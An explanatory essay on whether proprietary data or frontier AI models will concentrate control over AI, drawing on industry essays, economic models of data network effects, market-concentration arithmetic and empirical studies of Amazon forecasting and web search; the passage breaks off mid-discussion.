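# Whether proprietary data or frontier models will concentrate control over advanced AI

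## What would it mean for data or models to concentrate control over AI?

A few companies train the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, and a very large number of organisations use them. Control here means the practical ability to change, audit or restrict an AI system in use. One view is that models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so control will pass to whoever holds data that others cannot get. The competing view is that control will stay with the few developers of the most capable models.

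### From training to use

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and first decides who may use it. Training starts from random weights. The program goes through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. In later rounds, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

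A developer can release a finished model in two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model only as a service, sending text and getting text back, usually for a price per token. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer of a closed model can later change it or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

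The deployer is the organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft the letters that patients take home. The hospital can write instructions that accompany every request, covering house style, which drugs to flag and when to leave a decision to a doctor. It can add retrieval, in which software searches the hospital's files for passages about the patient and pastes them into the request, so the model can draw on records it wasn't trained on. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as ten thousand letters that senior doctors have corrected. Many deployers combine all three methods.

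Control depends on where the hospital's knowledge ends up. Instructions and retrieved documents stay outside the model, so the hospital can take them to another supplier. Fine-tuning puts the knowledge into the model's weights. If the hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model, it has the resulting file. If it fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer normally keeps the altered weights, and the hospital has to start again from its corrected letters when it changes supplier.

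### Two claims that could be false

The data view holds that models will become interchangeable to buyers, so that sellers compete mainly on price (economists call this commoditization), while proprietary domain data stay scarce. These are records about one field of activity, such as medicine or law, that one organisation holds and others cannot freely obtain. For example, if five suppliers offer a model good enough to draft discharge letters, a hospital's corrected letters are what a rival hospital lacks. The claim fails if a frontier model drafts equally good letters without them. It also fails if the cheaper models are too weak for the work, because buyers then still depend on whoever has the best model.

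The frontier view is that the best model stays scarce and that its developer can replace or acquire proprietary data. The developer can replace data by relying on the model's general ability to make up for missing records, or by generating practice material. It can acquire data by licensing the records, buying the company that has them, or collecting the same knowledge from customers as they work. This view is wrong if rivals quickly match the best model on the tasks people pay for, or if the holders of important records can keep them to themselves and general ability can't make up for the loss.

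Both claims might be false, since chipmakers, cloud companies or firms that already have the customers could hold the stronger position. Each claim might also be right about a different field. People on both sides think specialised knowledge is valuable, but they disagree about whether it will stay with those who have it now.

### The memo, Nadella and Karp

The claim that models confer no lasting advantage became famous through a leaked internal Google memo of April 2023, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is investors' slang for a barrier that protects a company's profits from rivals. The writer argued that programmers outside the large companies were improving freely available models so quickly and cheaply that no laboratory could expect to keep its lead. According to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), the memo's title has since become the main line of attack on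 the valuations of AI laboratories. But the data view also requires that the advantage pass to the owners of data. If models earn no lasting profit, the advantage might instead pass to nobody, and customers would get lower prices.

In his essay *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (14 June 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says AI models can continuously absorb the expertise of people and organisations and turn it into a commodity. He therefore argues that a firm should put less effort into picking the best model and more into building what he calls a learning loop. The firm writes private tests of whether a model improves the results it cares about, trains models on records of its own work, and keeps its accumulated knowledge in a form that software can search. Each improved workflow yields better material for the next round of training, so the firm's advantage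 compounds. The firm should also be able to replace the underlying general model without losing what the system has learned.

Nadella warns of a world in which every company cedes value to "a few models that eat everything they see." This is the outcome the frontier view describes, and he treats it as a real possibility, although the essay is usually read as a case for data over models. He predicts that politics would not tolerate this outcome, not that economics would prevent it. Firms have to adopt the learning loop for it to work as a remedy, and the essay does not measure how many could.

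In July, Nadella wrote that companies using closed models pay for tokens and also hand over the know-how that makes the models useful (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much to AI labs*). He explained that this know-how might leak through prompts, the steps that AI agents take and, above all, people's corrections of wrong answers.

A third essay, Nadella's *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (6 December 2026), makes the commoditization argument directly. He writes that additional capability already brings little return on many well-defined business tasks, because models can already do them. His example is a system for processing trade claims that the consumer-goods company Unilever built with a Microsoft team. The builders began with a frontier model, wrote a benchmark, and collected claims data and records of the system's runs. They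 then optimised open-weight models until these achieved comparable results on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost, and Unilever kept control of the intellectual property. This is a single case, reported by the supplier without figures. Nadella's general advice is still to start with the most capable model available and to keep sending difficult cases to frontier models. On this account, cheaper models take over the routine work, and how much control a frontier developer keeps depends on which tasks remain difficult.

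Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued more bluntly on CNBC on 1 July 2026 that businesses were getting no value from the tokens they bought and were handing over their intellectual property in the process. Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI pose*, found little evidence for the accusation. The leading developers' stated policies rule out training on business customers' data unless the customer opts in, and few customers are in a business that an AI lab would plausibly enter. Palantir nonetheless followed up with a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty". The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes its fourth point: "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate." That goes further than the data view, because it implies that a firm needs its own weights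 as well as its own records. Such a firm is worried about who can change its model, so it doesn't treat models as interchangeable goods to rent from the cheapest supplier.

Both men describe a world in which their companies do well. Nolan points out that Microsoft sells the private cloud environments that Nadella recommends, along with software that lets customers switch between models. Palantir sells a platform that connects models to a customer's data and, according to Kahn, charges based on the value of the result. Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia also offer a package that runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on the customer's own infrastructure, including in secure environments cut off from outside networks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Microsoft's interests are more mixed than Palantir's because it has invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests don't make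 the argument wrong, but they make the two executives' confidence weak evidence. The laboratories' assurances about customer data are weak evidence for the same reason.

### The reply: a lead can last when a model does not

Nicolas accepts much of the memo's case. Any given level of capability rapidly becomes cheaper, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But Anthropic and OpenAI release new models at a median interval of eight weeks. By the time an open-weight rival has matched one of their models, customers who want the best are already using its successor. An individual model therefore loses value over time, but a laboratory can keep its advantage by continuing to produce new ones.

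kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* makes a related argument. It describes an AI company as "the machine that builds the machine", which no particular model defines, and argues that the best labs also need to own the product and the relationship with the customer. Use of the product reveals where the model falls short, and the developer can train the lessons back into it. If that is right, a company with a leading model can also use it to gather data, and the leak that Nadella warns about helps that company stay ahead.

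The reply depends on demand, because a four-month lead is worth money only while customers have work that a four-month-old model does noticeably worse. By Nadella's account, Unilever's trade claims are no longer that kind of work, but research, software and security may remain so for a long time. The reply also needs the same few laboratories to keep leading. If the lead passed regularly among a dozen companies, the newest model would always be scarce, but no single developer would have lasting control.

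### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of the sales or use in a market. Economists commonly measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. With shares s₁ to sₙ,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is the sum, 3,000. A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000, and a market of n equal firms has an index of 10,000 divided by n. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, here about 3.3. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if the largest firm took over the smallest, the shares would be 50, 30 and 20 and the index would rise to 3,800.

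Incomplete figures can also give a minimum value for the index. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 percent of corporate spending on AI, up from 67 percent a year earlier. The index is lowest if they split that share evenly, at 43 percent each, which gives 3,698 before counting any other company. Shares can look different when measured by usage instead of spending. On the model marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026, closed models received 72 percent of the money but accounted for about three in ten of the paid tokens.

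The choice of layer matters even more. Suppose a hundred hospitals of equal size all run one supplier's model. Each hospital has 1 percent of the market for treatment, so the index among hospitals is 100 × 1² = 100, which is very low. Among suppliers of the model it is 10,000, the maximum. Whether "medical AI" counts as concentrated therefore depends on which layer is measured.

The hospital example also shows a gap in the data view. If each hospital keeps its own patients' records, the index for data is 100 too, even though the records may be valuable and impossible to obtain elsewhere. Scarce data concentrate control only if somebody pools them, for instance a single company that stores the records of all hundred hospitals and has the right to train on them. Otherwise the data view, if true, implies that control will be spread out, which is roughly the outcome Nadella says he wants.

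### Profit is not control

The index does not measure what a supplier can do with its share. If the hundred hospitals all run one closed model, its developer can change the behaviour of every one of their systems overnight. If they instead run copies of one open-weight model on their own machines, the index for models is still 10,000, but the developer has no access to the copies. The division of money does not measure this power either. The hospitals might keep 98 cents of every dollar the system saves them and pay the other two to the developer of a closed model, yet be unable to stop that developer from withdrawing it.

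Control over an AI system consists of the powers to change, audit and restrict it, which different parties can hold. Changing a system means altering its weights, its instructions or the documents it draws on. Auditing means examining the system and the records of its use closely enough to establish what it does and why. Restricting means limiting who may use it and for what, or stopping it altogether. A hospital using a closed model can rewrite the instructions but can change the weights only as far as the developer's service allows. It can check every letter the system drafts and still know little about how the model was trained. The hospital can stop using the system at any time, and the developer can end the hospital's access without its consent. Governments can also intervene without taking a share of the revenue. Nolan reported in July 2026 that a US decision to block access to Anthropic's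 Fable 5 models had led companies to consider spreading their work over more than one supplier.

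## When does having more data keep rivals out?

Scarce data concentrate control only if the firm that holds them can stay ahead of firms that don't. The usual argument that it can is based on the data network effect. A company uses data from its users to improve its product, and the better product attracts more users, who generate more data. For example, more drivers using Google Maps improve its traffic predictions, which attract more drivers.

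### What the loop needs

Having more data keeps rivals out only if the data improve something buyers care about. The economists Hagiu and Wright contrast smart televisions with TikTok in *Is knowledge power?* A television maker can record everything its customers watch, but people choose a set mainly for its picture and size. TikTok arguably owes its success to its recommendations.

For data to keep rivals out, the product also has to keep improving as more data comes in. A smart thermostat needs only a modest amount of use to learn a household's preferred temperatures, so a new company's thermostat soon performs just as well. Nest made the first smart thermostat but later faced serious competition from ecobee and Honeywell. Even a huge stock of data gives no lasting lead if it quickly becomes outdated.

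Finally, rivals must have no other way to get the same result. They can sometimes copy a visible feature without any data, or get similar records elsewhere. The Tokyo start-up Vaak trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage, but other start-ups can obtain such footage fairly easily. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, but public datasets and better algorithms have largely removed that need, and many companies now offer speech recognition. A large company may also have the wrong kind of data. The founder of x.ai, whose software agent arranged meetings by email, pointed out that Google had no records of an agent negotiating with a person, despite running Gmail and Google Calendar.

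### What a smaller error is worth

Suppose a product's error rate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records it has learned from. The uncertainty of a statistical average shrinks at the same rate.

error = 1/√n

With 10,000 records, the error is 1/100, or 1 percent. With 1,000,000 records, a hundred times as many, the error falls by 90 percent to 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent.

If the product diagnoses a disease and each wrong diagnosis costs 50,000 dollars in later treatment and compensation, the difference in accuracy decides which firm clinics choose. Among 1,000 patients, the firm with less data makes ten errors and the firm with more data makes one. The nine extra errors cost 450,000 dollars, or 450 dollars per patient. If the service normally sells for less than that, the firm with less data couldn't win a clinic's business even by giving its product away.

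If the product instead suggests spellings, and each wrong suggestion wastes one cent's worth of the user's time, the same gap is worth nine cents per thousand suggestions. Users would gain more from a slightly more comfortable keyboard.

Even in diagnosis, the gap keeps rivals out only if they can't get the records. At a dollar each, the missing 990,000 records would cost $990,000. The smaller firm would then no longer have to charge $450 less per patient, so it would recover the cost after 2,200 patients. If hospitals refuse to sell, it can't close the gap this way.

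If a regulator allows no more than 0.2 percent error, a firm needs 250,000 records before it can sell anything. Similarly, Hagiu and Wright argue that in driver-assistance systems, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy can account for most of the economic value because mistakes can kill people. More data may therefore be valuable to buyers even when it improves accuracy only slightly.

### Buying customers to get their data

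Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, turn the loop into a model of two firms, an incumbent that is already in the market and an entrant that usually has less data. In each period both firms name a price, and all customers go to the firm with the better offer. To a customer, the product of firm i is worth

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

where sᵢ is its value without any learning and Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the customers. The function fᵢ is the firm's learning curve. It never falls as Nᵢ grows, and in the basic version it eventually reaches a ceiling. This is across-user learning, meaning that every customer benefits from the pooled data of all customers.

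Winning today brings data that improve tomorrow's product, so a firm may be willing to sell below cost today. Working backwards from the point where both firms have finished learning, Hagiu and Wright find that the entrant wins now and in every later period if s_E − s_I is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δᵗ [f_I(N_I + t) − f_E(N_E + t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Otherwise the incumbent wins every period. The discount factor δ is the present value of a dollar received one period later. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's lead in learning, comparing how each firm would progress if it won every period from now on.

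For example, suppose two products are equal apart from learning. The incumbent has finished learning, which makes its product worth 10 dollars a year more to each customer. The entrant has no data, but its better algorithm would add 12 dollars a year after one year of use. To win the first year, it must sell at 10 dollars below cost. From then on its product is 2 dollars better, and it earns 2 dollars a year. If δ is 0.9, those earnings are worth 18 dollars at the start, which exceeds the initial loss, so the entrant takes the market. If δ is 0.8, they are worth only 8 dollars, and the incumbent keeps the market.

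In this model, the firm that creates the most value, counting future learning, serves every customer. This result assumes that firms know each other's learning curves and can finance early losses. It doesn't guarantee that customers gain, because the leader only has to beat its rival's offer, and the rival stops subsidising customers as the lead grows. Forcing the incumbent to share its data can restore competitive pressure. But an entrant that expects free data has less reason to attract customers with low prices beforehand, so customers can end up worse off.

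The value of a data lead also depends on how the product improves with more data. Some products need a minimum amount of data before they learn anything useful. Until both firms reach that minimum, how much more data each firm needs matters more than how much it already has. An advance that lowers the minimum for both firms then helps whichever is closer to it. If both firms are already improving along the same curve, an advance that lets them sooner reach the point where more data stops helping favors the entrant, because the incumbent's lead lasts for less time.

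### Learning about one customer

Software that drafts discharge letters might learn which dosing instructions confuse patients by drawing on data from all the hospitals that use it. It might also learn one hospital's house style. Learning the house style is an example of within-user learning, in which a product improves for one customer based on that customer's own past use. This acts like a switching cost, because a hospital that changes products has to start again with one that hasn't learned its style.

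For within-user learning, Hagiu and Wright find that the condition for winning is the same as before, except that N now counts one customer's past purchases. Yet the winner earns less than it would from across-user learning. A hospital that looks ahead knows that each year with the leader makes the rival's product relatively less attractive to it and weakens its later bargaining position, so it demands a lower price now. With across-user learning, a single customer is too small to affect the rival's future and has no reason to ask for compensation. Within-user learning also gives the firm no advantage in attracting customers who have never used the product.

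When a product improves by learning from both a customer's own history and other customers' data, customers' beliefs about which firm will win can decide the outcome. Each customer wants to settle with one firm, and prefers the one they expect everyone else to choose. If all customers expect the incumbent to win, it can win even with a worse product.

Hagiu and Wright consider two free products that both start without data, and calculate how much better an entrant must be to win when consumers expect its rival to win. The required advantage is the discount factor δ times the smaller of the value of across-user learning (improvement from other users' data) and the average discounted value of within-user learning (improvement from a user's own data). If either value is zero, consumers' beliefs about which product will win stop mattering. Hagiu and Wright infer that Google probably benefits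 from a real network effect in search, even though trying Bing is free.

### Why data usually protect less than users do

An ordinary network effect arises when users want to reach other users, as on a social network or a marketplace. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that this usually protects an incumbent better than data do. A new marketplace can't make up for missing sellers with a better algorithm, but a firm that lacks customers' data can often buy other data or learn more from what it has. A few large customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may supply all the data it needs. Buyers also seldom notice that products improve with customers' data, so they tend to compare today's products rather than bet on which firm will improve faster.

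A data loop also needs continuing work to collect, clean and secure the records and improve the algorithms. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, contrasts this with the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Craigslist took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees and no ratings or reviews, because buyers go where the sellers are.

These arguments are judgements based on cases, and Hagiu allows for exceptions. An incumbent with unique customer data may be hard to displace, though such data are rare. A company that customises a language model through long use may also find it hard to switch to another, even if other customers don't benefit from what the model learns from that company.

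### When the market tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach the opposite conclusion about how worrying a data advantage is. In their model two firms take turns investing in quality. Each customer brings in a fixed amount of revenue, for example from advertising. A firm that served a share D of customers in the previous period pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

to raise its quality by x. Here γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much users' data help. If α is 0.4, the first small improvement costs 0.08 per unit of quality for a firm with 80 percent of the market and 0.32 for its rival with 20 percent. The leader can improve more cheaply, so it gains customers, and the next improvement becomes cheaper still.

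In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the market tips to one firm from almost any starting gap in quality, given a long enough horizon. Both firms then innovate little. The laggard gives up because it knows the leader can match any improvement at lower cost. The leader can then spend little on innovation because it faces no active competitor and its data deter entry. If quality decays without maintenance, the market still tips as long as the decay is slow enough, but the leader has to keep investing a little.

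A newcomer with similar costs needs more than half the market right after launch to win eventually, and even some newcomers with better technology fail. Data from one market can also lower the cost of innovation in another. Prüfer and Schottmüller argue that Google's many place-related searches gave it an advantage in digital maps, and they call the spread of dominance from market to market a domino effect. Requiring firms to share user data removes the cost difference that tips the market toward one firm. The effect on overall welfare is ambiguous because the two firms also duplicate spending on innovation.

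The contrast with Hagiu and Wright comes mainly from an assumption about prices. In their model, a firm with less data can pay for customers now out of the profits it expects later. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's, the laggard can attract customers only by raising quality, which costs it more than it costs the leader. Hagiu and Wright's own analysis supports this explanation, because if prices have to stay at zero and learning is across users, customers compare only today's products. In the earlier example, the incumbent would offer 10 dollars of learned value and the entrant none, so customers would stay with the incumbent and the entrant would never reach its 12. Suppliers that sell AI models by the token or by subscription can offer discounts, but a free service has little room to cut its price.

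Prüfer and Schottmüller emphasise another assumption, that quality has no upper limit. They use it to explain why their market tips when markets in older models of learning need not. If quality had a ceiling, the leader would improve more slowly as it approached the limit, and a laggard that kept some customers would catch up. Accuracy has a ceiling. A firm with an error rate of 0.1 percent can gain at most 0.1 percentage points, while a firm at 1 percent can still gain a full point. Scientific research has no obvious ceiling. But this assumption can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hagiu and Wright's results also hold without a ceiling.

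The two models also cover different decisions. Hagiu and Wright treat improvement as an automatic result of serving customers and don't ask whether the winner will keep investing. So their finding that the right firm wins doesn't rule out that it will stop innovating afterwards.

### What the data are for

Both models assume that firms use data to make better products. de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *Data and Competition*, allow for other uses. In their framework a firm chooses u, the value of its offer to customers, and earns r(u, d) from each customer, where d is the quality of its data. With D customers, better data lead the firm to improve its offer if

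(∂D/∂u × ∂r/∂d) + (D × ∂²r/∂u∂d) > 0

The expression in the left-hand brackets is the mark-up effect. Better data make each customer more profitable, so the firm competes harder to attract customers. The expression on the right is the surplus-extraction effect, which is negative if data make the firm better at taking value from its existing customers.

Suppose data raise a product's quality to V(d) and the customer pays a price p. The offer is then worth u = V(d) − p to the customer, and the firm earns V(d) − u from each one. The surplus-extraction effect is zero, meaning that data don't change how much revenue the firm gives up by improving its offer, and better data lead to a better offer. Customers also benefit when insurers monitor driving, because the insurers can offer more cover without encouraging carelessness. A grocer that uses loyalty-card data to tailor each shopper's discount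 can charge people closer to the most they would pay, and its general offer may get worse. With targeted advertising, whether the offer improves depends on how customers feel about advertisements and how the data change advertisers' demand.

According to De Cornière and Taylor, the same conditions help to show whether data are a barrier to entry. When an incumbent uses data to improve its offer, its customers benefit, but an entrant has fewer customers to win. If the incumbent instead uses data to extract more from its customers, it may leave an opening for a rival. Hospital records are therefore more likely to protect a supplier that uses them to draft better letters than one that uses them to work out how much each hospital can pay, though how much the letters would improve has to be measured.

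### Experience with one model

In AI, the organisation that learns from users may not be the one that trains the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a deployer that adapts one developer's model and can later switch to a newcomer's. Using the model teaches the deployer's staff how it behaves, where it fails and how to test it. This lowers the cost of adapting the same model family again, but it doesn't improve the developer's model.

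The developer also chooses how open to be, for instance by publishing documentation, tools or weights. Openness makes its model easier to adapt, but the deployer can reuse some of the same resources with a rival's model. If both suppliers later offer the same fee and the same openness, the deployer stays when

kQ ≥ η

where Q is its earlier use, k is the value of experience per unit of use, and η is the developer's earlier openness. Suppose kQ is 0.4 and η is 0.2. An adaptation project that would otherwise cost 100,000 dollars then costs about 71,000 with the familiar model (100,000 ÷ 1.4) and about 83,000 with the newcomer's (100,000 ÷ 1.2). The deployer stays, although the two models are equally capable.

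When experience matters little, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let the deployer leave later. When it matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the deployer. If experience matters enough, the developer cuts its initial fee, because heavier use builds the know-how that will keep the deployer there, and it can then be more open again. A cheap and fairly open model can therefore be part of a plan to keep customers. A law requiring full openness could backfire, because the developer could no longer retain the deployer. The developer would raise its initial fee, and the deployer might invest less in adapting the model. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when this lowers overall welfare.

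They assume that the models differ little in capability, so their analysis doesn't show how much better a newcomer would have to be to overcome the deployer's experience. But if the data view is right, models will be nearly equal, and even then a deployer's own records and habits can strengthen the position of the developer it already uses. This effect weakens, and the openness trap can disappear, if the deployer can carry its experience to another model. Nadella advises that a firm should be able to replace its general model without losing what it has learned. If firms could follow this advice, their experience would be portable.

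## How large is the data advantage when it is measured?

Economists have measured the value of extra data mainly in online retail and web search, where companies keep years of records and soon learn whether a forecast or search result was good. More data clearly improved a small search engine's results for unusual searches, but data from additional products hardly improved Amazon's forecasts.

### More weeks or more products

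Amazon forecasts weekly demand for each product in its warehouses, up to a year ahead. If a forecast is too low, the product sells out, and if it is too high, Amazon may have to sell the surplus at a discount. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) compared five years of these forecasts with actual sales in 36 product lines, including books, clothing and electronics. It distinguished between having more data because a line has more products (N) and because each product has more weeks of sales history (T).

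Statistical theory predicts that the avoidable part of the forecast error shrinks at the rate

1/√N + 1/√T

Suppose a line has 10,000 products with four weeks of history each. Ignoring constants, the sum is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Quadrupling the number of products would reduce it only to 0.505, while quadrupling the number of weeks would reduce it to 0.26.

The measurements fit this pattern. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, though by less and less. Adding products made little difference, except in new product lines with only a few thousand products. Amazon's forecasters told Bajari and colleagues that they didn't train on all their data and often regarded the growing range of products as an engineering problem. Forecasts also improved over the years for a given number of products and length of history, probably because the team built better models and had better computers.

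In the theoretical model that accompanies these results, a retailer's forecasts do not become more accurate in percentage terms merely because it sells more of each product, since a week with ten times the sales still counts as one week of data. This weakens the case for a data network effect in forecasting.

Bajari and colleagues caution that histories lengthened while Amazon's technology was improving, so they can only put bounds on the effect of longer histories. They also limit their conclusion to demand forecasting. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and his three co-authors were Amazon employees or contractors, while competition authorities were asking whether data entrench large platforms.

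### Popular and rare searches

Search engines learn from query logs, which record how many people clicked on each result after each search. A large engine has more of these records, but it may also have a better algorithm, and outsiders can't easily tell which improves its results. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, separated the two effects by working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. One night in April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from 0.1 percent to 100 percent of its click records, without changing its algorithm or web index. To imitate a smaller data set, it multiplied every click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so ten clicks on a page for a given query became one at the 10 percent level and zero at the 1 percent level.

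Cliqz also sorted a week of German users' queries by popularity.

| Distinct queries, most popular first | Average searches a week | Share of traffic (rounded) | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
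| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

The last column comes from human ratings. Klein and colleagues showed the top five results for 493 of the queries to two research assistants and several hundred online workers, without revealing which search engine had produced them. On popular queries, the raters found Cliqz about as good as Google. On the two rarest groups of queries, which make up 74 percent of the traffic, Cliqz was much worse, while Google's quality fell only slightly.

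"Rare" here means rare in Cliqz's records. Google may receive the same query many times a day, which is exactly its advantage.

The experiment probably understates the harm from having little data, because a real shortage would also make the remaining counts noisier and give the algorithm less to learn from. But Cliqz could remove its own data and not add Google's, so the experiment doesn't show whether more data would have let it catch up. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large engines share data is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Cliqz announced that it was going out of business shortly after the experiment.

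### Losing the market leader's suggestions

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, measured how users responded when a smaller firm lost access to a leader's data. A Chinese technology company runs an app whose search box suggests ways to complete a query, a feature with about 100 million monthly users. The company ranked its own suggestions together with those it fetched from the country's leading search engine. In a 108-day experiment on more than 2.3 million users, it withheld the leader's suggestions from a randomly chosen subset.

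The rate at which those users clicked on the suggestions they were shown fell by 4.6 percent on average. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent fall in this rate lowers clicks on the top search result by 1.85 percent. Losing the feed therefore reduced those clicks by a little under 1 percent.

The damage also faded as the company gathered its own records of the searches in question. The click-through rate was 8 to 9 percent lower in the first three weeks but about 4 percent lower in the last few. Lei and colleagues infer that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own data collection. In a second experiment, the company kept the leader's suggestions but ranked them lower, which may preserve some of the benefit without the same dependence.

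The 4.6 percent doesn't measure the effect of data alone. The company lost finished suggestions, which also reflect the quality of the leader's algorithm, and it still had its own data. But its users were doing their own searches, whereas the raters in the Cliqz study were paid to judge lists of results.

### Better results and larger market shares

A data advantage in search concentrates the market only if the extra data improves results and users move to the better engine. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied both steps for Google and Microsoft's Bing, which together have 93 percent of desktop search in the United States.

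Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to estimate how search quality, measured by the click-through rate on new queries, improves as Bing collects more data. The relationship is logarithmic, so every doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points to the click-through rate. If Bing had Google's data, they estimate that the rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They warn that this estimate needs strong assumptions and is "more speculative than the rest of our findings."

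An experiment on 2,354 people, 96 percent of whom had used Google for most of their searches, measured how search quality affects market share. Some Google users were paid $10 to make Bing their default for two weeks, and for part of this group a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That change is too small to distinguish from chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

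Experience with Bing mattered more. When asked to choose a search engine, 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing. Of those who took the $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33 percent kept it when they had to choose again after the payment ended. Many said it was better than they had expected.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated several policies. Giving Bing Google's data barely changed market shares. Removing users' inertia and their mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent. When every browser started with Bing and offered a choice later, Google's share fell by 15 percentage points and consumers were about as well off as before.

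The simulations model which existing search engine people choose, so they can't show whether data sharing would encourage a new engine to enter. They also don't test how sharing would affect firms' incentives to innovate, the main focus of Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory of tipping. The experiment left out mobile phones. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, one had been a litigation consultant for Google, and Microsoft supplied the logs, so the team had ties to both companies.

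### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the extra data describe. Amazon's forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of that product's sales, and Cliqz's results for a query improved with more clicks on that query. Data on other products or already popular queries soon stopped helping. In both cases, extra data were valuable when the firm had few observations of the specific product or query.

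The effect of extra data also depends on the size of the firm. If Google has ten times as much data as Bing, any tenfold increase is worth 1.3 percentage points on Allcott and colleagues' logarithmic curve. An engine on the same curve with a thousandth of Bing's data would be 3.9 points behind Bing. Klein and colleagues' ratings are consistent with this, because Bing's results for rare queries were rated much closer to Google's than Cliqz's were. A shared data set could therefore help a newcomer considerably but do little for the established second-place engine.

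Averages can also hide the cases a buyer cares about. Suppose software drafts 1,000 discharge letters, ten of which concern an unusual combination of drugs. More data reduce the error rate on those ten from 40 to 20 percent and change nothing else. That is two fewer errors, so the overall error rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. But if those two errors would have put patients back in hospital, the data may determine which product the hospital buys.

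Klein and colleagues note that Google, Bing and Cliqz rank in the same order on average quality as on market share. Three firms are too few to show that quality caused the shares, and Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that modest differences in quality explain little of Google's lead over Bing. Bigger differences might still matter, since no one in that experiment had to use an engine as weak on rare queries as Cliqz.

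### From click records to language models

Diminishing returns probably carry over from search to general AI models, since they follow from ordinary statistics. The disadvantage on rare queries carries over less well. A click record belongs to a particular query. Cliqz's algorithm could borrow from similar queries, but it still did badly on searches it saw once a week. Training a language model changes weights that the model uses for every answer, so it can often answer a question nobody has asked before by drawing on text about related matters. Klein and colleagues mention Microsoft's 2023 addition of a version of ChatGPT to Bing as a possible example of a rival gaining ground through a better algorithm.

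General ability doesn't help with facts that the model has never had access to. A model can't learn from public text which drugs a certain hospital stocks or what a patient's last blood test showed. Such facts are like the sales history of a new product at Amazon, for which records of other products were a poor substitute.

Feedback is also less clear for chatbots than for search. A click is easy to collect and a fairly clear sign that a result looked useful, but somebody who closes a chatbot may have got what they wanted, given up, or accepted a wrong answer without noticing. A company with many chatbot users therefore gets a lot of data, but part of it is hard to learn from. Corrections by experts are more informative, which is why Nadella worries about them most.

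Search data also still help chatbots directly. A chatbot usually runs a search and reads the results before it answers a question about recent events. If the search engine misses the right page, a more capable model may improve the answer's writing but not its accuracy.

### Did the data-rich companies lose?

In *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Manne and Auer use the early history of generative AI as evidence against the data view. They argue that if large stocks of user data gave companies a decisive advantage in neighbouring markets, Google, Meta and Amazon should have led. Meta had arguably the world's largest collection of real chats, but the breakthrough came from OpenAI, a much smaller company. In April 2023, ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million visitors and Bard 19.5 million. The leading image generators, Midjourney, Dall-E and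 Stable Diffusion, didn't come from the big platforms either.

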